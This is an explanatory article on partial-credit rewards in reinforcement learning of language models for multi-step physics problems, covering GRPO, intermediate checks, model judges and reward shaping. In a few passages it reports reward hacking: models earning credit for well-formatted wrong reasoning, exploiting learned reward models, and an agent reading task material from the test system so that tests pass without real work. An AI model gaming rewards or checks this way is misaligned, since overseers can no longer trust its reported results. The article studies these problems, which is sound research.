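# Partial credit for verified intermediate results in training language models on multi-step scientific problems

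## What is partial credit, and why might a learner need it?

Partial credit is reward for getting part of a problem right. In the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it means rewarding a model for a sub-result that a program or a judge can verify, even when the final answer is wrong. The sub-result might be an intermediate quantity, consistent units, or the share of tests that a piece of code passes. Teachers mark physics exams in much the same way. Training usually gives a model 1 for a right final answer and 0 for everything else. Researchers call this a binary or outcome reward; a plainer name is final-answer reward. Some researchers report that adding partial credit helps models start to learn problems they could not solve before, while others warn that it teaches models to write tidy derivations of wrong results.

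The dispute matters most for problems with several steps, where each result feeds the next. Many physics problems are like this. Most of the 500 questions in *PHYBench* (2025), a physics test for language models, require long chains of reasoning in which the solver has to pick the relevant laws, combine them, and discard irrelevant effects and unphysical solutions. *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026) describes a system that writes physics problems automatically, each with a count of the distinct formulas it needs. Of these problems, 57.5% need three formulas and a couple need six.

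In a typical three-formula problem, a 4 kg block starts from rest at the top of a smooth ramp 5 m high. It slides down, crosses 4 m of rough floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and then hits a spring with a stiffness of 800 N/m on a smooth stretch of floor. If g is 9.8 m/s², how far does the spring compress?

The standard solution tracks the block's energy. At the foot of the ramp the block has mgh = 4 × 9.8 × 5 = 196 J. Friction on the rough floor removes μmgd = 0.25 × 4 × 9.8 × 4 = 39.2 J, which leaves 156.8 J. The spring absorbs all of that, so ½kx² = 156.8 and x = √(2 × 156.8 / 800) = 0.626 m. A grader can look for three numbers: 196 J, 156.8 J and 0.626 m. An intermediate check is a test of any one sub-result, whether against a reference value like these, by a program, or by another language model acting as judge.

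A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and picks each partly at random, so its responses to the same problem can vary. A trainer can therefore have it try a problem repeatedly. Each complete response is an attempt, which most papers call a rollout. Suppose four attempts at the block problem come out as follows.

| Attempt | What the model does | Energy at foot of ramp | Energy after rough floor | Answer |
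|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gets everything right | 196 J | 156.8 J | 0.626 m |
| B | Drops the factor of 2 in the spring equation | 196 J | 156.8 J | 0.443 m |
| C | Forgets friction after the first energy | 196 J | 196 J (wrong) | 0.700 m |
| D | Works with speeds and never states an energy | none | none | 0.626 m |

Attempt D is correct. The model finds a speed of 9.90 m/s at the foot of the ramp and 8.85 m/s after the rough floor, then converts the second speed directly into a compression with x = v√(m/k). Attempts B and C are wrong, but few teachers would give them the same mark. B has the right physics with one algebra slip, while C treats the floor as frictionless.

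### Learning from right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of high-scoring attempts become more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable. The adjusted model then tries again. This process requires a way to recognise a right answer, but no worked solutions.

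The Chinese company DeepSeek made this method famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model had to put its answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A final-answer reward can evidently improve a model a lot, at least on problems it already solves occasionally.

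The algorithm underneath was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A reward of 1 means little on its own, because on an easy problem every attempt earns it. Older methods trained a second neural network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and samples a group of G attempts at the same problem, then compares each attempt's reward with the rest of its group. The result is the group-normalised advantage:

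$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\left(r_j - \bar{r}\right)^2}$$

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Implementations differ in where they put ε; *MedLoc-R1* (2026) has it under the square root.) Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size.

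With the final-answer reward, the four attempts at the block problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for A and D and −1 for B and C. GRPO weights every token in an attempt by that attempt's advantage. The update therefore makes the lines in B that correctly arrive at 196 J and 156.8 J less probable, with exactly the same weight as the line in C that ignores friction. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize this in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* because a slip in the last step counts against the good steps as well as the bad one. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* that a near miss gets no more credit than an attempt that fails immediately.

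Much of the blunt method's unfairness averages out over many groups. If finding the 156.8 J raises the chance of a right answer, attempts that contain it will on average score above their group's mean, and training will favour that step in the long run. But this requires enough attempts to reach the right answer, and on hard problems too few do.

### When every attempt is wrong

Suppose the model had produced only attempts like B and C. Every reward would be 0, so the mean and every advantage would also be 0. The model learns nothing about the problem from an all-wrong group like this. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) derives a gradient of exactly zero for this case, leaving aside two terms in GRPO's objective: a clip that limits the size of each update, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The DeepSeekMath paper puts that penalty outside the advantage, so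 it remains in an all-wrong group, but there it can only hold the model near where it started. Some trainers also skip the division by σ, as in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), but the advantages are still zero.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the update depends on the spread of rewards within the group, however many attempts were wrong. A group in which every attempt is right gives no update either, but that hardly matters because the model can already solve the problem.

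Suppose a problem has five steps, and a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct attempt is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. With 16 attempts per question, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, the chance that all of them fail is 0.969¹⁶, or about 60%. When that happens, the update uses none of the attempts, even though many of them contain several correct steps.

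Most of the remaining groups have only one success. Of all groups, 31% have exactly one successful attempt and only 9% have two or more. A lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, and each of the 15 failures has −0.26, so almost all of the push comes from a single attempt. If that attempt succeeded because two errors cancelled, the model learns both errors. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) treats this formally: when successes are rare, the part of the update that comes from them rests on very few samples, often one, and noise swamps it.

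Sampling more attempts per question reduces the share of all-wrong groups, but it helps much less as problems get longer. DeepSeekMath used 64 attempts per question, which would cut that share from 60% to 13% in the five-step problem. Getting it below 5% would take 95 attempts. With ten steps, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, and 94% of groups of 64 would still be all wrong.

Errors on real problems are not independent random events, since a model that misunderstands friction will tend to misunderstand it in every attempt. The same calculation can start from the success rate of a whole attempt, which avoids any assumption about steps. *I-SDPO* (2026) does this for groups of 16 attempts. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, every attempt in a group fails 18.5% of the time, and at a 20% success rate the figure falls to 2.8%. An average over a set of problems can hide how often this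 happens. If the model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine, its average success rate is also 10%, but 90% of its groups are all wrong.

The loss is large in actual training runs. On the hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts, and the paper calls the rest the "dead zone". In the runs behind *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trained models to act over many turns, about 40% of the attempts in a batch had an advantage of zero. These attempts also weaken the update from the others, because the algorithm averages over the whole batch. If half the batch has zero advantage, the update from the other half shrinks by half. In physics, *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on exam and competition problems, with eight attempts per group.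 In 29.9% of the groups, all eight attempts received the same final-answer reward.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) goes further and reports that, across saved versions of the model, the share of problems with no correct attempt correlated at −0.86 with performance. I would not put much weight on this figure, since a weaker model fails more problems more or less by definition, and the correlation can't show whether the failed problems affect performance or the reverse.

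### Other ways out

Partial credit is one way to handle a group of responses that are all wrong. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists several others. A trainer can shift sampling to other problems, filter out groups whose responses all receive the same reward, compute advantages from the failed responses themselves, revise those responses using the reference answer, or use outside guidance to suggest approaches the model would rarely try.

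Choosing better problems takes the fewest resources of these, and it helps a little. Singh and colleagues had a small predictor estimate the model's chance of success on 24 candidate problems at a time, and trained mostly on those with estimates nearest one half, where a group of attempts is most likely to include both right and wrong ones. For the same number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points on one small model and 0.8 on another. Plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the method's accuracy. The method passes over problems the model never solves, in the hope that practice on easier ones will make them solvable. If it doesn't, the trainer still needs something to reward on those problems.

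The same experiments show that measuring progress can take a lot of computing. Singh and colleagues also tried a dense reward, which takes many values across attempts, whereas a sparse reward is zero for nearly all of them. They cut each solution at five points, sampled several continuations from each point, and used the share that reached the right answer as a measure of progress. The continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. At an equal token budget, the model finished 14.3 points behind plain GRPO, and none of four dense variants came out ahead even with equal training time. These results apply to estimating progress by sampling continuations. By contrast, comparing a stated energy with 156.8 J takes almost no computing, and Yang and colleagues generated automatic physics checks for all 1,080 of their training problems for $5.35.

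### A signal where there was none, or pay for wrong conclusions

Partial credit would let the model learn from the sixteen discarded solutions. In the five-step problem, half of all attempts get the first step right and a quarter get the first two. If the reward counts the correct steps before the first error, all 16 attempts in a group earn the same reward only about once in 65,000 groups, compared with three in five under the final-answer reward. The model can then improve at the steps it sometimes gets right, which makes complete solutions more likely, until the final answer also provides a useful signal. Yang and colleagues argue that science suits this approach because it is often easier to verify a physical claim than to derive it. For example, a few lines of code can test whether a solution conserves energy. When Yang and colleagues added such tests to their reward, the share of groups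 in which every attempt earned the same reward fell from 29.9% to 9.3%, and 64.1% of the attempts in all-wrong groups earned something. On this view, attempt B should earn more than attempt C, and a reward that scores them equally wastes information from attempts the model has already generated.

One argument against partial credit is that every attempt in the same 64.1% ended in a wrong answer. Anyone who builds the spring mount from attempt B will build it for 0.443 m, which is wrong, even though the two energies above that number are correct. Normalisation makes the problem worse. If one attempt in an all-wrong group of 16 earns 0.1 and the others earn nothing, its advantage is +3.87, the same as for a lone right answer. The model may also find ways to collect the credit without doing the physics, which is called reward hacking. In an example from *Physics-R1* (2026), the right answer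 is 19.6 and the model answers 42.0, but with units and a fraction in the working, the attempt earns 0.45 under a five-part reward. Training then pushes the model towards well-formatted wrong reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 for a related reason, having seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Checks written as code are harder to fool, but Yang and colleagues still report a false-positive rate of 15.8%, mostly from errors in the final simplification, which their tests did not cover. Checks can also fail good work. A grader that looks for 196 J and 156.8 J will find neither in attempt D, and could easily score that correct solution below attempt B.

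## Which intermediate results can be checked, and what does passing a check tell us?

Every intermediate check sometimes fails good work, and most also sometimes pass bad work. For example, the search for stated energies fails attempt D, even though its work is good. The table below shows the results of seven simple checks on the four attempts at the block problem.

| Check | A (correct) | B (loses a factor of 2) | C (forgets friction) | D (correct, uses speeds) |
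|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression within 5% of 0.626 m | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| States both 196 J and 156.8 J | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Formula for the compression equivalent to the reference | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Closeness of that formula to the reference, out of 100 | 100 | 53 | 27 | 100 |
| Answer has units of length | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Spring energy = starting energy − friction loss | pass | fail | fail | pass |
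| Spring energy = starting energy | fail | fail | pass | fail |

### Numbers

The simplest check compares a number v from the attempt with a reference value r and passes if |v − r| ≤ τ|r|, where τ is the tolerance. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems, allows 5% on numerical answers unless the question requires an exact integer or fraction. Some tolerance is necessary because a solver who takes g as 10 m/s² gets a compression of 0.632 m, which is 1% too high but should still pass.

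But mistakes in the physics can fall within the same margin. If the rough patch were 0.4 m long instead of 4 m, forgetting friction would change the compression from 0.693 m to 0.700 m, and attempt C would pass. Checking the final answer is also less strict than checking the energy just before it. The compression grows with the square root of the energy, so a 5% tolerance on the compression accepts an energy that is off by about 10%.

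Numbers can also match by coincidence. In the original problem, the friction loss is 39.2 J and the block's weight is 39.2 N. A program that looks for 39.2 and ignores units will find it in attempt C when the model writes out mg, even though the model never considers friction.

When a numeric check fails correct work, the reference is often at fault. One optics problem that Xu and colleagues collected requires a distance to within about 20%, and its solution accepts anything from 10 to 17 cm. A flat 5% rule around the listed answer of 13 cm would reject 11 cm. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, Huang (2026) searched for errors in the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), the main world physics competition for school students. One question required contestants to read a point off a graph of orbital speed against distance from a galaxy's centre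 and calculate the mass of the central bulge as M = v²r/G. The official scheme accepts 9 × 10⁸ solar masses, give or take 25%. But the printed curve falls faster than it could for any spherical galaxy, so different points give different masses. A contestant who accurately reads a point near the peak and uses the right formula gets a mass outside the accepted range. Huang instead compared each answer with the mass calculated from the contestant's own point.

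### Formulas

Olympiad answers are more often formulas than numbers. In Xu and colleagues' collection, 7,767 answers are symbolic expressions and only 1,449 are numerical values.

A program can test whether two formulas are equivalent by subtracting one from the other and trying to simplify the difference to zero. The reference for the block problem is x = √(2mg(h − μd)/k). Attempt D amounts to x = √(2g(h − μd)) · √(m/k), which passes because it simplifies to the same formula. This check rarely passes a wrong formula, but it fails correct ones when the simplifier can't reduce the difference to zero, or when the solver makes a reasonable approximation that the reference doesn't make. *HIPHO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a test made from 13 olympiad exams, therefore uses a rule-based comparison first. If that finds no match, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether the two answers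 mean the same thing.

Equivalence is all or nothing, so B and C fail alike. *PHYBench*, the physics test from the previous section, also measures how close a wrong formula comes. Its expression edit distance treats a formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and symbols and numbers at the tips. It counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the model's tree into the reference tree, with a discount when a large branch is missing as a whole. Dividing this count by the number of nodes in the reference tree gives a relative distance r, and the score is

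$$s = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } r = 0 \\ 60 - 100r & \text{if } 0 < r < 0.6 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct formula scores 100, and every wrong formula scores below 60. The reference formula for the block has 15 nodes when written out in the obvious way, though software may arrange the tree a little differently. Attempt B lacks only the 2, so r = 1/15 and the score is 53. Attempt C lacks the whole five-node friction term and scores 27. A teacher would rank them in roughly the same way.

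But the ranking breaks down easily. Suppose a solver writes h + μd instead of h − μd, so that friction speeds the block up. The formula is again one node away from the reference and scores 53, the same as B. A solver who leaves out the spring stiffness k gets 40, well above C, although the resulting formula doesn't give a length. A real error would also score well. One IPhO question asks for a tension that pushes a mass away from its starting point. When Huang had Gemini 3.1 Pro draft 20 solutions to it, five had an extra minus sign, which turns the push into a pull. By the formula above, such an answer would still score about 52.

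### Units and conservation laws

A units check compares the dimensions of the two sides of an equation, or of an answer and the quantity the question asks for. It would catch the solver who leaves out k. It passes B and C because neither a missing factor of 2 nor a missing friction term changes the dimensions. It also passes the reversed tension, and it would pass an energy reported as a torque, since energy and torque both have units of newton metres. When correct work fails the check, the cause is usually notation. Many physicists set the speed of light to 1, or drop the units in the middle of a calculation and restore them at the end.

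Units can also catch mistakes in the reference itself. The official IPhO solution contains the formula

$$h = \frac{3t_b^2}{2a^4}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^3}{\rho^3 g}}$$

for a length h, where t_b is a time, a is a length, σ is a surface tension, ρ a density and g the acceleration due to gravity. Huang found an algebra mistake in it. The right-hand side has no dimensions at all, so a units check would have flagged it immediately. An equivalence check against this line would fail every solver who derived h correctly. Oddly, a numeric check would pass them, because the official solution uses the correct formula for the value it prints on the next line.

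Conservation laws constrain an answer more than units do. The spring in attempt B stores ½ × 800 × 0.443² = 78.4 J, half the energy the block has when it reaches the spring, so an energy balance reveals the error without a reference answer. But someone has to decide which energy terms to include. A program that requires the spring to store all of the block's starting energy, 196 J, passes attempt C and fails both correct attempts (last row of the table). Including the friction loss fixes this, but whoever writes the check must then solve most of the problem.

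A law can be true and still not apply to the situation in which a model uses it. In *PhysScope*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a model working on a problem in which a rope makes an angle of 30° in one position and 53° in a later one. The model represents the later position correctly but puts the 30° into its equation for the later speed, so it gets the wrong final speed even though its energy equation is correct. Their system makes the model record which objects, which moment and which conditions each relation covers, so that a program can look for mismatches. This works only if the model records those things correctly, and the system cannot trace a dependency that the model leaves out. Liu and colleagues say that a passed check establishes only consistency with the rules the program ran.

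Their checks have four possible results: pass, fail, unknown and unsupported. Most reward programs return only pass or fail. For attempt D, a search for stated energies should return unsupported, since the attempt gives no value for either energy. The section on credit for units and equations discusses whether such credit improves a model's physics.

### Sub-functions in scientific code

A long scientific calculation splits naturally into functions that a program can test separately. *SciCode* (2024), a coding benchmark that scientists wrote from problems in their own fields, divides 80 research problems into 338 smaller ones, each with its own tests. A test runs the model's function on chosen inputs and compares the output with a reference implementation's.

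For the block problem, one function might return the energy at the foot of the ramp, another the energy after the rough floor, and another the compression. Unlike someone grading a written solution, the tester can give the second function the correct 196 J even if the model's first function is broken, so one mistake doesn't carry into the later results.

An incorrect function can pass if the tests leave out the inputs that would break it. If the rough patch were 25 m long, friction would stop the block after 20 m and it would never reach the spring. A function that subtracts the friction loss without checking whether the block stops would return −49 J in this case, but it passes every test with a short patch. When a correct function fails, it is usually because the question didn't specify a convention, such as whether to return the energy lost or the energy left.

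Test writers can look for both errors before training begins. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of this 320-billion-parameter model for scientific and general work check their tests. Where possible, they confirm that a reference solution passes and that the unfinished starting code, or a deliberately wrong solution, fails. They also review whether the tests accept valid alternative implementations. Even so, they caught an agent reading material about its task in software that the test system had installed, so a pass may mean that the model found the answer rather than worked it out. A separate section covers what happens when training rewards a model for the share of tests it passes.

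### Molecules and other specialist answers

Other sciences need their own rules for when two answers match. Chemists often write molecules as strings, and ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC. A chemistry program converts each string into a graph of atoms and bonds and compares the graphs, so both strings pass.

Depending on its settings, the check can accept a wrong structure or reject a correct one. If it ignores the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms, it treats the two mirror-image forms of carvone as one compound, although one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. If it compares the graphs strictly, it may reject a molecule that exists in two rapidly interconverting forms because the solver drew one form and the reference answer shows the other.

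The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* lists chemical equivalence, structural similarity and task-specific constraints among the rewards for generating and editing molecules, and it allows partial credit for some tasks. Numerical answers are scored with a fixed error scale or tolerance. For sets, such as the positions in a protein that bind another molecule, the reward depends on the overlap between the predicted and true sets.

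An overlap score should penalize guessing. Suppose 10 of a protein's 100 positions are binding sites. If the score were the share of true sites that the model names, naming all 100 positions would earn full marks. Dividing the number of correctly named positions by the number that are either named or true sites lowers that score to 0.1, which is still higher than the 0 for a careful answer of five positions that are all wrong.

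These rewards depend only on how close the final answer is to the correct one, so a good derivation with a mistake in its last line earns the same reward as a lucky guess that is equally close.

### Where the reference values come from

The most authoritative source is an official marking scheme, which Olympiad organisers write for human examiners and which gives a few tenths of a point for each step. Seven of the 13 exams in Yu and colleagues' collection have one. They turned each scheme into a list of criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each criterion separately. A language model used this way is called a model judge. Four of the exams come with several official solutions, and for these Yu and colleagues grade an attempt against each solution and keep the highest score. Attempt D would get credit under this rule if one of the official solutions used the speed method.

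Most problems have no marking scheme, but a language model can produce the steps to be graded. It can split a reference solution into intermediate results. Xu and colleagues instead have the judge split the attempt's derivation into key steps and score each one 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly correct) or 0 (wrong). The average is the attempt's process score, which is separate from the grade for its final answer. Attempt D loses no credit under this method, because it doesn't have to contain particular numbers.

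The drawback is that the judge must decide whether a step is right, which is harder than deciding whether it matches. The score also depends on how the judge divides the attempt into steps. Attempt B earns two thirds if the judge finds three steps and only the last is wrong. If the judge also counts "list the given quantities" and four similar lines as steps, the same attempt earns seven eighths.

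When the problem allows it, recomputing an intermediate result is an easy way to check it. A program can calculate 196 J and 156.8 J from the mass, the height and the friction coefficient, and it can produce reference values for new inputs without extra work. The Sage developers use recomputation for supplementary questions about a scientific input, such as how many atoms in a molecule meet a set of conditions. But some of their targets come from the outputs of another prediction program. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* states that a reward on those targets measures whether the model uses the supplied prediction. A model that repeats a wrong prediction therefore still receives the reward.

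Even good references contain errors. Xu and colleagues re-examined 800 of their problems and found no faulty solution steps. Huang, however, found three errors in a single IPhO paper: the impossible galaxy curve, the formula without dimensions, and a graph that shows light shifted towards higher frequencies when the geometry in the question requires lower ones. He found no earlier public mention of any of them, although several papers had used the exam to test language models.

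### Penalising a slip once

A wrong number early in a solution makes nearly every later number wrong. Human examiners handle this with a rule called "error carried forward". They deduct the mark for the original mistake, then judge the later steps on whether they follow correctly from the wrong value.

Suppose each of the three numbers in the block problem is worth one mark. Attempt B gets two. If the marker only compares numbers with reference values, attempt C gets one mark for its 196 J and none for its results after the rough floor. But C's last step is valid, because a block arriving with 196 J would compress the spring by √(2 × 196/800) = 0.700 m, as C concludes. If the marker carries the error forward, C also gets two marks.

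A program can apply the examiner's rule if it encodes how each result depends on the one before. The plain check compares the attempt's k-th value, v_k, with the reference value, r_k. The examiner's rule compares v_k with f_k(v_{k−1}), the result of applying step k's correct calculation, f_k, to the attempt's previous value. It needs a small program for each step, while the plain check needs only a list of numbers.

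Two solutions that GPT-5.2 graded for Xu and colleagues show that model judges apply the rule unevenly. In one, a model had to find the thickness of a thin film from a graph of the light passing through it. It derived the right formula but misread the spacing between peaks as 10 THz instead of about 2.35 THz, so it calculated a thickness of 11.5 μm instead of the reference answer of about 50 μm. The judge gave the misreading 0 but gave the final calculation 0.5 because the formula and the unit conversion were correct.

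Another model calculated how much heat a gas absorbs as it expands from V₀/2 to V₀, and wrote 27/4 for a coefficient that should have been 21/4. It then integrated the wrong expression correctly, but the judge gave the integration step 0 because the wrong coefficient carried through to the result. If correct work based on an earlier error earned full credit, the first solution's score would rise from 0.70 to 0.80 and the second's from 0.50 to 0.70. A range check would have caught the coefficient error, since the wrong value puts a turning point at a volume of 9V₀/8, which the gas never reaches.

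The rule has a weakness when used to train a model. An early mistake, such as leaving out friction, can make the rest of a problem easier, and the model still gets credit for the later steps. In a problem with five equally weighted steps, a model could guess the hard first result wrong, do four routine calculations with that guess, and get 80% of the credit.

### How often do sound steps end in a wrong answer?

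Xu and colleagues gave their problems to 18 models and reported each model's share of right answers and average process score. Every model's process score was higher than its answer score. The last column of this table, calculated from their figures, shows the lowest average process score that the wrong attempts could have had. It assumes that every right answer came with flawless steps.

| Model | Right answers (%) | Process score (out of 100) | Lowest possible average for wrong attempts |
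|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.2 | 33.7 | 47.6 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 49.6 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0 | 42.6 | 24 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 7.5 | 20.2 | 14 |

A wrong attempt by one of the stronger models typically contains a fifth to a third of a good solution, or more. Prize-winning students also scored higher on process than on answers, with 65.2% and 48.5% respectively, counting the best of two or three scores for each problem.

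Few of these wrong attempts resemble attempt B, which had sound physics and a slip at the end. Failures confined to the last step were most common for Claude Opus 4.6, at only 7.8%, and its first error came on average between the second and third steps. Xu and colleagues also sorted 100 of its wrong solutions by cause. In 31 the model had misread the physical situation, in 25 it had used the wrong law or misapplied one, in 18 it had made an algebra mistake, and in 6 a numerical one. Much of the partial credit on these problems would therefore go to opening steps, as it would for an attempt that found 196 J and then ignored the floor.

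Calculation slips still account for part of the gap between answer and process scores. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a Python interpreter on 400 problems, a set that over-represented numerical and equation answers. Its answer score rose by 15.0 points, but its process score rose by only 9.3. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, gained 3.5 and 1.0 points.

The process scores are averages over three model judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are also among the models tested. Human experts graded 800 of the responses as a control. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' average differed from the human score by 0.06 in mechanics, 0.12 in modern physics and 0.13 in optics. Agreement was 0.81 to 0.87 between pairs of judges and 0.95 between two human experts. The gap between process and answer scores is mostly larger than these errors, but not by much. Claude Opus 4.6 had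 the highest process score of any model and was one of the three judges that produced that score.

### Model judges and human markers

Yu and colleagues compared their grading with a human expert's on the 2024 IPhO theory paper, using one set of solutions from each of two models. These are the total points:

| Solutions by | Human expert | Answers only | Steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Steps, GPT-4o as judge |
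|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8 | 18.8 | 24.6 | 18.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.7 | 12.3 | 18.3 | 14.3 |

If only the answers had been graded, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have lost about a quarter of the points that the human marker awarded, and Claude 4 Sonnet about a third. These fractions are a fair estimate of how much credit an experienced marker gives for work that ends in a wrong answer, though some of those answers may have been right but failed the comparison.

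Yu and colleagues conclude from the same comparison that Gemini 2.5 Flash comes close to a human marker, while Huang cites it as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash cannot reproduce human grading accurately. Both readings have some support. The judge's exam totals differ from the human's by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, but the scores for the exam's six parts differ more. The judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.0 points on one part where the human gave 4.4, and 2.8 on another where the human gave 3.8. Across the twelve part scores, the typical difference is about half a point, on parts where the human awarded 3.6 points on average. These errors cancel in an exam total but not in GRPO, which compares attempts at a single problem, so Huang's reading is the relevant one for training. The choice of judge also matters a great deal. GPT-4o scored Gemini 2.5 Pro almost six points lower than the human did. A later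 section covers judges that grade steps during training.

### Right answers from flawed steps

The opposite case, a right answer at the end of a bad derivation, is harder to measure because most graders check only the answer. Xu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Grok-4.2 gave the right answer to 33.7% of the problems but fully completed only 21.8%. If "fully completed" means that every step got full marks, as their analysis of first errors implies, then Grok-4.2 reached the right answer despite a flawed step on at least 11.9% of all problems, which is more than a third of the problems it answered correctly.

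The true share is probably lower, because judges sometimes deduct marks for brevity. For example, one solution found the entropy change when two balls at different temperatures reach equilibrium, and everyone accepted its final answer. GPT-5.2 gave an intermediate step 0.5 because the solution didn't explain the reversible path behind its formula. A human expert gave the same step 1.0, reasoning that the formula already follows from such a path.

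One of the usual remedies for cases like attempt D is to give each question the higher of its answer score and its step score, as Yu and colleagues do, so a right answer always gets full marks. Huang objects that this inflates scores whenever a right answer comes from wrong reasoning. He notes that such answers are common when language models do mathematics and could occur in physics too, although he gives no figures for physics. The ordinary final-answer reward has the same problem.

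### Marking a perfect paper

Huang's results show how much judgment marking takes even when every solution is correct. He built a system around Gemini 3.1 Pro that drafts several solutions to each question and merges them, ran it five times on the 2025 IPhO theory paper, and marked the results by hand. Every run got full marks. The model came out seven months after the exam, and Huang acknowledges that it may have been trained on the questions. He also names no second marker. Neither point affects the difficulties he had with the marking scheme.

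Correct solutions often skipped a step that carried points. Huang instructed the model to write in as much detail as possible, which made this rarer but did not stop it. He deducted nothing if an expert could easily fill in the missing step, a rule he admits is somewhat subjective. Some solutions took a completely different route from the official one, and these got full marks if an expert could verify them without filling any gaps, which cannot be determined by comparing them with a list of reference values.

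The official scheme also gave points for steps the question didn't ask for. One question, worth 0.9 points, asks for the orbital speed at every distance from the centre of a uniform sphere of matter, under a modified theory of gravity. The scheme gives 0.1 points for the behaviour at very large distances and another 0.1 for the behaviour very close to the centre. All five solutions gave the correct speed at every distance, but some didn't work out these two limits separately. A program following the scheme line by line would have taken up to 0.2 points off a complete and correct answer.

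## What does a denser reward do to learning, in theory?

A marking scheme that grades students fairly can still train a model badly, because in reinforcement learning the marks also affect what the model does next. Partial credit is a kind of reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards along the way when a learner would rarely reach its goal by chance. Researchers used reward shaping long before they trained chatbots, and a theorem from 1999 sets out when the added rewards are safe.

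### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

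Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the end. Every step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the trainer adds 3 points for each step forward, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. An agent that repeats the trip enough times collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. If the trainer also takes away 3 points for each step back, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the trainer added rewards.

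Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, turned this repair into a general rule. The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Klassen's row the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. When γ is 1, the extra rewards around any loop sum to zero, which is how lecture notes from Brown University (2024) explain why circling no longer pays.

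The theorem states that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged, where a policy is any rule for choosing actions. The proof takes a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. It equals the immediate reward R plus γ times the best value available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

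$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

The optimal values must satisfy this equation when the learner receives R + F, so they are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the same subtraction works for any policy. Every policy loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the order of the policies doesn't change either.

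Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that lacks this form can make a worse policy look best, unless it only rescales the original reward. The bicycle's reward lacked this form because it gave credit for moving toward the goal without penalizing movement away from it.

### What a failed attempt keeps

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model's response fits this framework. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Trainers nearly always set γ to 1, and the model usually gets a single reward, at the end of the response.

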